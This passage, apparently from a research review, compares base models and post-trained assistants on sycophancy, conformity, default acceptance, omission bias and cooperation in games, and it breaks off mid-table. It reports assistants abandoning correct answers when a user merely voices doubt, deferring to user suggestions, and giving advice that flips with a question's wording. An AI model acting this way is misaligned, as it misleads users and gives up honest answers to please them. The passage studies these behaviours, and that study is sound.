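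After post-training, attributing the claim to the professor or the user added two to four units over a bare mention in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In Llama 3.1 Instruct and the final Tülu 3, these additions stayed close to their base-model values. In every lineage, a small penalty for the unreliable speaker appeared only after post-training. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore comes mostly from pretraining, though some post-training recipes amplify it considerably and others barely change it.

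Checks on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, gave similar results. Size had little effect on firmness, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had smaller leads than the 8-billion-parameter assistant. Larger base models and assistants both gave more weight to the professor relative to the user, which suggests that this shift comes from pretraining. No base model penalized the unreliable speaker more than trivially, while some of the larger assistants did so heavily.

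Some apparent conformity may be an effect of mere mention, because nine participants who all answer B also mention B nine times. The random-answer control that Zhu and colleagues used doesn't isolate this effect, since it spreads the mentions over several options. In one conforming answer they analyzed, Llama 3 8B Instruct relied heavily on the repeated letter. Conformity also fell when a single sentence reporting the majority's choice replaced the list of answers (see the section on changing heuristics).

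Repetition can't explain all deference, at least in assistants. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a test in which the user described an option without using its letter or wording. For example, the user might believe the answer was "the green organelle in plant cells" instead of "target chloroplasts". Three assistants, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, gave in to such descriptions more often than to a directly named option.

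The same work traced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of the prompt to the current position. On questions where the model always gave in, replacing the output of four heads with their output from a run without the opinion cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. None of the ten heads with the largest effects was an induction head, a type that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. The model was apparently processing the opinion's meaning as well as repeating its words.

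### A study that finds almost no deference in most base models

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that post-training is largely responsible for this susceptibility. They compared base models and assistants from five families using seven kinds of misleading cue, including an answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option, worked examples with wrong answers, and a forged earlier reply in which the assistant chose the wrong option.

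Each question was paired with a version that added a cue. A pair counted only if the model was right without the cue and, with it, either kept its answer or switched to the one the cue suggested. Across all cues, the Llama 3.1 base model switched on 11 pairs and the assistant version on 5,953. The user's suggestion is the cue closest to the tests described above, and its total counts over four datasets are as follows.

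| Family | Base: switched / kept | Base: share switched | Assistant: switched / kept | Assistant: share switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 / 410 | 0.5% | 896 / 1,752 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12 / 648 | 1.8% | 425 / 2,573 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 19 / 206 | 8.4% | 811 / 1,406 | 37% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 46 / 592 | 7.2% | 918 / 1,199 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 457 / 1,344 | 25% | 378 / 2,480 | 13% |

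In four model families, the assistant flipped far more often than the base model, which is the opposite of what the other groups found. Yao and colleagues reply that flip rates don't measure how a base model already ranks sources. That is true, but it can't fully reconcile the results, because firmer answers should make assistants flip less often than base models.

A likelier explanation is that the base models produced few usable pairs. Across all cues, the Llama 3.1 base model produced 3,173, a quarter of the 12,686 produced by the corresponding assistant. The base model may have had trouble with the prompts themselves, as Gupta and colleagues note that base models rarely gave a readable answer letter when the prompt contained a misleading argument. A gap in knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, since Yao and colleagues measured nearly equal MMLU accuracy for the two models.

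A base model that kept choosing the same letter would look extremely resistant in this test because no cue would change its answers. It would still be right by luck on about a quarter of four-option questions. The published counts fit that possibility but don't establish it. A chat format alone wouldn't explain the apparent resistance, because Yao and colleagues also ran base models inside chat templates, and suggestions still swayed their answers.

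Among the base models, Qwen2.5 produced the most usable pairs and was the only one to switch often. That may mean that deference shows up whenever a base model can handle the test. However, Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. The base model could have learned to defer from those assistants, in which case its deference would come from their post-training.

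Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the base model's internal activity differed between questions on which an assistant had switched and those on which it had held firm. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across the four families other than Qwen, the average score was 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 when it didn't. For five of the other cues, the averages were 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. The base models thus responded internally to an explicit suggestion, even in a test where they almost never acted on it.

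The evidence that post-training plays a role is stronger for those other cues, which go beyond deference to a speaker. In the OLMo-2 lineage, the switching rate over all cues rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. Because SFT also makes a model much better at following a prompt's format, the increase probably reflects both greater susceptibility to the cues and the ability to take the test at all.

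All of these results come from reading the model's probabilities for a single answer letter. Gupta and colleagues ran a pilot in which the models reasoned before answering, and found that the internal signal of giving in was much weaker and largely unrelated to the one in direct answers. The way an assistant responds to a suggestion may therefore have a different explanation when it reasons first.

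### Giving up an answer under objection

Base models and assistants differ more clearly when the user objects to the model's answer. Yao and colleagues had each model answer a question and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply offers no reason or alternative, so the model has little evidence for changing its answer.

The questions that each model had answered correctly were sorted into five equal groups by how firm the answer was, measured by its lead over the other options. The base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral gave up at most 20% of their answers in nearly every group, and almost none in the firmest. The exceptions to the 20% limit were Qwen2.5's two least firm groups and a dataset with only two options per question. The released assistants gave up more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of them. Even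 in the firmest group, the assistants gave up between 6% and 52%. At every level of firmness, each assistant gave up more answers than its base model.

Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training adds this habit rather than merely amplifying something the base models do. That fits the results for firmly held answers. For loosely held ones, the difference is more one of degree, since moderate amplification could produce the rise from 20% to 50%, a fourfold increase in the odds.

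The intermediate checkpoints show that capitulation can appear without preference optimization. Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT, and DPO then reduced the behavior. In OLMo-2, capitulation was present after SFT and increased at each later stage. Preference training can evidently increase or decrease capitulation, as the theory predicts when judges sometimes reward agreement and sometimes reward correction. But only one complete comparison, from the Llama 3.1 base model to Tülu 3, supports the claim that SFT created the behavior, because the OLMo-2 base model could not be tested this way.

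When the user's reply named another option ("I think the answer is B"), the assistants switched on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them no longer kept their firmest answers. OLMo-2 changed all of these, and the Mistral and Llama 3.1 assistants changed nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 Instruct, however, kept about three quarters of its firmest answers, more than its base model did.

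Base models also changed some answers under this stronger objection, which named an alternative. The Llama 3.1 base model switched about half of its answers regardless of its initial confidence, whereas the Mistral base model kept the answers it was most confident in. Post-training therefore creates the tendency to switch in response to doubt alone, but at least one base model already switches when the objection names an alternative.

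This difference helps explain an apparently contradictory result from Yang and colleagues, who found that base models gave up correct answers more often than the final assistants did. The Llama 3.1 base model did so 59.0% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the final Tülu 3, and the SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 lineages changed in the same direction. In their test, another language model wrote the rebuttals, which escalated from simple disagreement to arguments with a justification and a citation. A base model that gives up half its answers when the user names an alternative could easily give up 59% when the user also argues for it. The models also answered in free text, which makes base models' answers harder to judge.

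Not all assistants capitulate readily to bare doubt. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, objections without content changed only 0.8% of the answers of Gemma 2 9B's assistant and 10.7% of Mistral's, compared with 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers had kept only questions that each model still answered correctly after the options were swapped, so the models probably held these answers firmly. Yao and colleagues did not test Gemma 2, so their finding that every assistant capitulates may not extend to it.

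Two-turn conversations can't show what happens when a user keeps objecting or when the model has already explained its reasoning. Four or five checkpoints are also too few to show when in training the habit appears. Huang and Cai study this timing with 741 checkpoints, and the section on whole training histories covers their results.

### From single speakers to majorities

Most of these comparisons involve one speaker. Of these studies, only Zhu and colleagues tested base models and assistants with a group of separate speakers, and they did not measure push. De Marez and colleagues tested a sentence reporting that a majority favored the wrong answer. It flipped 21% of answers on average across their models, less than half as many as the word of one random person (46%) or an expert (55%). The study reports the effect of post-training only for these three cues together, so its separate effect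 on the majority cue is unknown. A one-sentence summary of a majority's view may also affect models differently than a list of each person's answer.

The phrasing of participants' answers also affected conformity in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Models conformed more when participants wrote something like "I think it is King's" than when they gave only the name, and even more when participants sounded confident. Hesitant participants influenced Llama 3 and Gemma 2 less than neutral ones did, as one would expect if the models treated the answers as evidence, but they influenced Mistral and Qwen2 more.

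Studies of released assistants describe more fully how conformity varies with group size, but they can't show whether it comes from pretraining or post-training because they have no base models for comparison. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had each model fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to find out which words it favored. The model then chose from two candidate words and two fillers, first alone and then after other participants had all chosen the candidate it favored less.

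When both candidates were words the model often produced itself, one other participant raised the share of the less favored word by 22 percentage points. Ten participants raised it by 49 points, but five were enough for almost all of that increase. The estimates for copying groups in the previous section level off in the same way, but an assistant could equally have learned the pattern in post-training.

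The content of the majority's answer mattered more than the number of people giving it. With ten participants, a word the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favorite gained 30 points, while a word with a very different meaning gained nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that models conform mainly where their initial preference is weak, although the result comes from only ten sentences.

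Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, varied how many of six other participants acted together on reasoning questions. In one setup, the six gave wrong answers in earlier rounds and the right answer in the last. Llama 3 70B then abandoned its own right answer 69.9% of the time when all six acted together, and 32.6% when only three did. This is closer to distrust of a group with a bad record than to conformity, but it also grew with the number acting together. In another setup, participants who had earlier been right gave a wrong answer. Qwen2 72B went wrong about 30% of the time when they all agreed and about 40% when one dissented, whereas in Asch's experiments with people a dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence.

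Conformity also depends heavily on the test. Qwen2 7B conformed little on the exam questions that Zhu and colleagues used. On the reasoning questions, however, when six participants gave a wrong answer, it missed 95.3% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The rate was 61.1% for Llama 3 8B and 10.0% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Weng and colleagues suspect that differences in training data and alignment methods explain such contrasts, but developers publish too little about either for them to draw a firm conclusion.

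## Accepting defaults and preferring inaction

A model can accept a default without anyone in the prompt favoring an option, because one option is already marked or in force. There is less evidence about where this habit comes from than there is for conformity. One study tested a base model and the assistant trained from it, and found a strong preference for inaction only in the assistant. The experiments with preselected options used finished assistants, so they can't show which stage of training is responsible.

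### Four habits behind one answer

Researchers often conflate four logically distinct habits. Keeping a preselected option means accepting the choice already filled in on a form or in a program. Preferring the status quo means favoring the existing state of affairs, whether or not anyone preselected it. Omission bias means judging harm caused by inaction more leniently than equal harm caused by action. Acquiescence means saying yes to a question regardless of its content.

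A customer who lets a subscription renew automatically accepts the default, keeps the status quo and does nothing. If the subscription lapses unless the customer renews it, keeping the status quo requires action, so a preference for the status quo conflicts with a preference for defaults or inaction.

Yes–no questions complicate matters because "no" often means "do nothing". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a person who is in a meeting when their roommate needs help. In a variation, the meeting hasn't started and the person is already sitting with the roommate. The table shows how four imaginary respondents, each with one fixed habit, would answer.

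| Question | Prefers inaction | Says no | Says yes | Helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting: do you leave to help? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the meeting: do you stay in it? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: do you go to the meeting? | No | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All four questions together separate the habits, but the two about leaving don't, because a respondent who prefers inaction and one who always says no would give the same answers to them. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this type. One pair asks whether to have a friend euthanize an injured deer, and whether to stop a friend who is about to do so. The paper counts two "no" answers as omission bias, but a model that simply tends to say "no" would get the same score.

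### Agreement wording and the lean toward "no"

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues made an early comparison of training stages in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023). They took questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panel and reworded them in ways known to shift people's answers. To test acquiescence, they replaced a choice between "more united" and "more divided" with a leading question that began "Wouldn't you agree" and offered "yes" or "no". They used 176 such pairs and had each model answer each version 50 times. They used another 40 pairs to test whether a model responds differently to "not allowed" and "forbidden".

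The base versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, were more likely than the chat versions to change their answers under these rewordings. But chat training didn't make the models more stable in general. Typos and scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers, had a larger effect on the chat models. In 23 of the 29 settings where such noise had a significant effect on both versions, the effect was larger in the chat model, and on average it was 81% larger. The chat models' greater stability under rewording is therefore hard to explain by their firmer answers, which do explain much of the drop in conformity.

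Tjuatja and colleagues saw no clear effect of instruction fine-tuning alone. But they tested this on only one model, Solar, whose developers had fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 on different data from Meta's. It is therefore uncertain which training stage caused the change in the chat models.

Later work suggests another reason why the chat models seemed insensitive. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean toward answering "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral options labeled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The acquiescence test by Tjuatja and colleagues makes a similar format change when it adds the leading phrase. A chat model could be sensitive to both changes and still show little net effect if the phrase pushed it toward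 "yes" and the format pushed it toward "no".

### Inaction in moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that post-training matters. It reports four studies, three of them with human participants. In the first, four assistants (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen of these, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set costs and benefits against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

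In the moral dilemmas, the assistants endorsed inaction more often than people did. In the collective-action problems, they were more altruistic than people, but only when altruism meant carrying on as before. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The assistants also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

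The second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", and found both in the assistants. The third, with 491 participants, found the same biases using everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. When the researchers reversed the question, so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average. The gap for the four assistants ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. An assistant could therefore advise for or against the same act depending on how the user phrased the question.

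According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the fourth study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

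A base model that says "yes" half the time to every question will score zero for both omission bias and yes–no bias, so it can appear unbiased without being good at the test. This objection is less serious for Centaur, which was trained to answer as participants in experiments do. Its result shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce the biases and that the content of the fine-tuning data matters. But it can't show what the pretrained model would have done if it had understood the task equally well.

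The comparison also treats chatbot training as a single step, so it doesn't distinguish the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from those of preference optimization. Maier told Dolan that rating answers by how positively people evaluate them isn't enough to detect and avoid such biases, which points to preference optimization. Assistants may learn to decline harmful requests and then carry the habit of answering "no" over to harmless questions. Removing refusals from the training data would test this explanation, and testing the checkpoint after each stage would show when the lean toward "no" appears.

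Post-training can bias a model toward "no" without teaching it anything new. A base model with no bias already says "no" half the time, so post-training only has to make that answer more frequent.

The size of the base model also seems to matter. On Lee and colleagues' 218 paired scenarios, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 Instruct answered "no" to both questions 49% of the time, compared with 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Larger versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 also did so less often than smaller ones. An explanation based on post-training has to account for this difference within model families. The absolute rates are less informative, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. Across the eight models they tested, the rate averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random selection.

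Wording and layout can also affect the results of moral tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. The yes–no bias appeared in all four assistants and in two sets of dilemmas, so a quirk of one prompt is unlikely to explain it. The evidence that the bias is absent before post-training is weaker, because it comes from only one base model.

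### One recipe, opposite results

A second kind of fragility comes from training. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a starting number called the seed. Developers usually release the model from one run, so a comparison between a base model and its assistant normally covers only that run.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases each time. They also swapped instruction datasets between base models. To measure each bias, they compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, where positive values mean the model shows the bias as people do and negative values mean it shows the reverse. The table gives their scores for status quo bias.

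| Base model and fine-tuning data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, Tulu 2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| OLMo 7B, Flan | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| T5 11B, Flan | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| T5 11B, Tulu 2 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

The runs in the first row all used the same base model, dataset and training settings. A researcher who had only the first run would report that the fine-tuned model strongly favors change, while one who had only the third would report a moderate preference for the status quo. The original OLMo assistant, which its developers had trained on similar data, scored −0.04, which would suggest no bias in either direction.

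Standard accuracy tests would not reveal this. The three OLMo models scored 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45 on MMLU. Training can evidently reverse how a model treats the status quo while leaving its knowledge almost unchanged.

Averaging three runs doesn't solve the problem. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.44, so a conventional 95% confidence interval for the mean extends from −1 to 0.86, almost the whole scale. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 19 runs. The interval is only a rough guide, since three values are too few to check whether the scores are normally distributed.

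Status quo bias is an extreme case, since the standard deviation in the same three models was below 0.2 for every other bias except negativity bias. Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a limited set of added parameters to save computing power, and full post-training may be more stable. Still, a half-point difference between one base model and one assistant would be weak evidence that post-training data had created or removed status quo bias. Similar results from several independently trained assistants, such as the four with a yes–no bias, are much harder to attribute to a seed.

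### Agents and preselected options

Agents are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as calling a program or clicking a button. They often encounter preselected options, because designers put these defaults into forms and online shops for human users.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapted a game that other researchers had run with people. The player chooses among baskets that contain different numbers of prizes. The value of each prize is visible, but the numbers are hidden, and the player loses two points for each one revealed. In half of the games, the player can first accept or decline a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total. Random play earns 150 points on average and optimal play 183.64.

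| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.91 | 174.92 |
| GPT-4o | 162.70 | 179.54 |
| o3-mini | 158.89 | 179.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.26 | 179.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 142.95 | 179.54 |

Four models that had differed by almost 20 points earned exactly the same amount once there was a default, most likely because they accepted it every time. People earned less, which suggests that they declined some defaults and then did worse on their own.

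Accepting the default was nearly the best strategy, though, because the default basket was good and taking it saved the cost of looking. The earnings therefore show that the agents relied heavily on the default, but not that they were wrong to do so. Distinguishing blind acceptance from sensible trust would require a test with bad defaults.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) included some defaults that made no sense. It used two games, each with four players and a single round. In the extraction game, each player takes 0 to 30 tokens from a shared resource, which becomes less productive as the group takes more. In the contribution game, each player gives 0 to 30 tokens, and everyone loses what they gave unless the group reaches 60. One default in the extraction game was 26 tokens, an amount that can't be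 justified by either self-interest or the common good.

The prompt stated the default number as the player's choice for the round and then added one of four sentences. The researchers measured the probability that each of seven released models assigned to each number. They defined the pull of a default as the number's probability with the default in the prompt minus its probability without it, so a rise from 5% to 75% is a pull of 0.7.

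| Wording of the added sentence | Pull, extraction game | Pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want" | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Explicit: "has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another" | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Permissive: "shown by default; select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Instructive: "The system suggests" the number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

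On average, the permissive sentence produced the weakest pull toward the default in both games, while the instructive one increased the pull only in the extraction game. But models differed widely. When the default was 18, the amount a self-interested player would take if the others did the same, Llama 3.3 70B gave it a probability of at least 99% under three wordings and 0% under the permissive one. GPT-5.1 gave the senseless default of 26 a probability of at least 92% under every wording.

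Defaults had a stronger pull when they conflicted with a model's own first choice than when they agreed with it (0.59 against 0.25 in the extraction game). Part of this difference comes from the measure, because the same change in an option's odds raises its probability less when the model already favors it. For example, if a default multiplies an option's odds by nine, an option that starts at 50% rises to 90%, a pull of 0.40, while one that starts at 90% rises only to about 99%, a pull of 0.09.

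Agents that operate graphical interfaces also respond to defaults. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery store, where each agent picked one product from each of six categories. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with either no reasoning or a high level of reasoning. Some agents saw a preselected product, some saw a cue about what other people chose, and some saw neither. Both the default and the social cue shifted the agents' choices. More reasoning made agents less susceptible to the default, mainly in each company's larger model, but more susceptible to the social cue, mainly in the smaller models.

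All three experiments tested released models, so they can show how strongly an assistant follows a default and under what conditions, but not whether its base model would have done the same.

### Do assistants read defaults as instructions?

Post-training may explain why language models accept defaults. Developers train assistants to follow instructions in the prompt, so an assistant might treat a preselected value as a request. Montero-Porras and colleagues consider this explanation possible, along with anchoring (a pull toward any number already in view) and patterns in the training data, but they do not determine the cause.

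Their results only partly support the explanation. An assistant that reads defaults as instructions should follow them less when the prompt tells it to pick whatever it prefers, and on average the seven models did. It should also follow a suggestion from "the system" more readily than a pre-filled value. In the extraction game, however, the explicit wording, which suggested nothing and said another choice was allowed, influenced the models as much as the instructive wording. In the contribution game, the system's suggestion influenced them less than the neutral wording.

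Which number was the default also mattered. Llama 3.3 accepted 18 almost every time under three of the wordings, but gave 26 a probability of no more than 1% under any of them. This looks more like weighing advice than obeying an order. People may also treat a default as an implied recommendation, so a base model could have learned this response from human text. GPT-5.1's tendency to choose 26 is harder to explain this way, because no reasonable adviser would recommend that number.

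Models could favor defaults partly because the prompt mentions them. Yao and colleagues found that naming an answer option makes it more probable even if nobody endorses it, in base models as well as assistants. Every default in the two games put a number into the prompt, and a model might simply repeat it. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 never chose 18 under the permissive wording, even though that wording also contained the number.

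The effect of reasoning is ambiguous. An agent that treated a preselected product as an instruction might stick to it after more reasoning, or might realize that the user had never asked for it. A base model has also read many texts in which people follow instructions, so evidence that a default works as an instruction would not establish how much SFT had added to the response.

### A test of preselected options across training stages

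None of these studies gave the same preselected option to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Researchers could adapt the extraction game to do this, using a fully open model family such as OLMo with checkpoints after pretraining, SFT and preference optimization. Each checkpoint would choose a number in four conditions: without a default, with a number that the prompt merely mentions, with a preselected number, and with an explicit instruction to choose that number. Researchers would vary the number so that some defaults were sensible and others senseless, and would run every checkpoint in both plain and chat layouts.

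Comparing the preselected number with the one that is only mentioned would isolate the effect of preselection. Measuring the change in log-odds, rather than the difference in probabilities, would keep a checkpoint's confidence from distorting the comparison. Researchers could also test whether each checkpoint can pick the number with the highest payoff from a simple table, which would show whether a base model unaffected by the default can follow the game.

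If the base model already favors preselected numbers over mentioned ones about as much as the assistant does, the assistant inherited the habit. If the difference appears only after SFT, and the response to a preselected number grows along with the response to an explicit instruction, that supports the instruction explanation. A second set of prompts should describe a number as the group's current practice without preselecting it, since a model may treat the status quo differently from a preselected number. The SFT stage would also need several seeds, because the three OLMo runs differed widely.

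## Cooperation and retaliation in repeated games

Unlike default acceptance, cooperation has been compared at scale in base models and the models trained from them. On average, the post-trained models cooperated less than their base models, and their cooperation fell more when they could see more past rounds. This conflicts with the common belief that preference training makes models nice. But several of the base models chose the same option almost every time, whatever the payoffs, so their high cooperation rates may not reflect a cooperative habit.

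### When cooperation pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points under commonly used payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does, but two defectors get 1 point each and two cooperators get 3 each. The public-goods game creates the same conflict between individual and collective gain in a larger group.

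In a repeated game, defecting can earn less than cooperating. Suppose there is always a 99% chance of another round, so the game lasts 100 rounds on average, and the partner cooperates until the player defects, then always defects. A player who always cooperates earns 300 points on average, while one who always defects earns about 104, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. A model that cooperates less in a repeated game is therefore not necessarily better at pursuing its own interests.

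### The belief that preference training makes models nice

Researchers sometimes attributed early assistants' cooperation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Brookins and DeBacker explained GPT-4's cooperation this way, as cited in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026). Results from other early assistants seemed to fit this explanation. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and seldom retaliated if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3, however, exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

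*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) also found that most of the models it tested were more cooperative than people. Gao and Raffo had five small open-weight models play 100 rounds and compared them with people in an experiment Montero-Porras and colleagues published in 2022. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones. Phi was the exception, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

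People became more guarded when they couldn't build a relationship with a partner, but the models barely reacted or became more trusting. A high rate that stays the same with any partner may be a fixed answer rather than a kind one. The comparison is also small, with one run per model and condition. (The next section covers a different question, whether models can predict the moves of individual people.)

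Larger surveys of assistants show no general tendency to be nice. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Anthropic's models all fell between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. All of these models had been post-trained, so post-training alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. The differences between companies could come from their post-training methods or from their pretraining data, which also differs.

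Language models' apparent kindness sometimes depends on how the options are labeled. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three large assistants, from the Llama and Qwen families, cooperated in every round when the prompt named the options "Cooperate" and "Defect" and asked for an immediate answer. With neutral labels, this uniform cooperation disappeared. Developers train assistants to be cooperative in the everyday sense, which may make them more likely to choose an option called "Cooperate", but their base models may already have had this tendency.

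### Seven lineages, with short and long memories

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of post-training more directly in *CoopShift*. They used seven model lineages with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath, Tülu 3 (built on Llama 3.1), Zephyr (built on Mistral) and Nemotron-Cascade (built on Qwen3). They tested three checkpoints from each lineage: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model after a later stage of preference or reward training. The later stage was direct preference optimization (DPO) in four lineages, RLHF in two, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in DeepSeekMath.

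Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in seven games. Besides the public-goods game, these included:

- a donation game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay to benefit the other two;
- a volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone but every volunteer pays a cost;
- an assurance game, in which joining a project pays only if enough others join;
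- a common-pool game, in which players can take a little or a lot from a shared resource;
- a trust game, in which an investor relies on two trustees to return money;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum and the lower claimant gets a bonus.

The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and instructed the models to maximize their long-run points. The models gave a rationale before each choice and had access to the last two rounds in some runs and the last forty in others.

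The table shows how cooperation changed when the visible history grew from two rounds to forty. The figures are averages across six games. They exclude the traveler's dilemma because its players choose an amount instead of cooperating or defecting.

| Stage | Change in cooperation | Lineages that declined |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After SFT | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

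Most of the difference between base and post-trained models was already present after SFT. The decline was 6.9 points larger in the SFT models than in their base models, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points. The later stage added 2.8 points, but the interval for that step includes zero. With only seven lineages, even the effect of SFT is barely distinguishable from chance.

### The memory curse

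Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had already named this decline and studied it in seven released models, using four games of up to 500 rounds with as many as 80 past rounds visible. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while cooperation stayed at or above 95% in the other ten. In the most striking case, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with two past rounds visible and 20.6% with 80.

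The content of the history reduced cooperation, since a long prompt alone did not have the same effect. Replacing the real record with an invented one of the same length, in which everyone had cooperated, restored much of the cooperation. *The Memory Curse* proposes that one defection provokes another and that both then stay visible for many rounds. As defections accumulate in the prompt, the model has more evidence against its partner and more examples of defection to repeat.

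Base models readily continue patterns in a prompt, yet most of them didn't suffer from the curse in *CoopShift*. This doesn't rule out simple repetition as the main cause, because a base model that begins by cooperating in self-play soon sees a record full of cooperation, and repeating that record would keep its cooperation rate high.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the curse. In *The Memory Curse*, Mistral 7B was fine-tuned on written reasoning from the public-goods game that emphasized long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, including in three games that were not in the training data. The examples were selected for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. Either way, the effect of SFT on cooperation depends on the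 demonstrations.

### Giving and its price

Post-trained models also cooperated less overall. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in two of the games with forty visible rounds. In the public-goods game, each contributed point returns 0.8 points to every player in the "favorable" condition and 0.4 in the "unfavorable" one. In the donation game, each donated point gives the other two players a total of 2.4 points in the favorable condition and 1.1 in the unfavorable one.

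| Stage | Public goods, favorable | Public goods, unfavorable | Donation, favorable | Donation, unfavorable |
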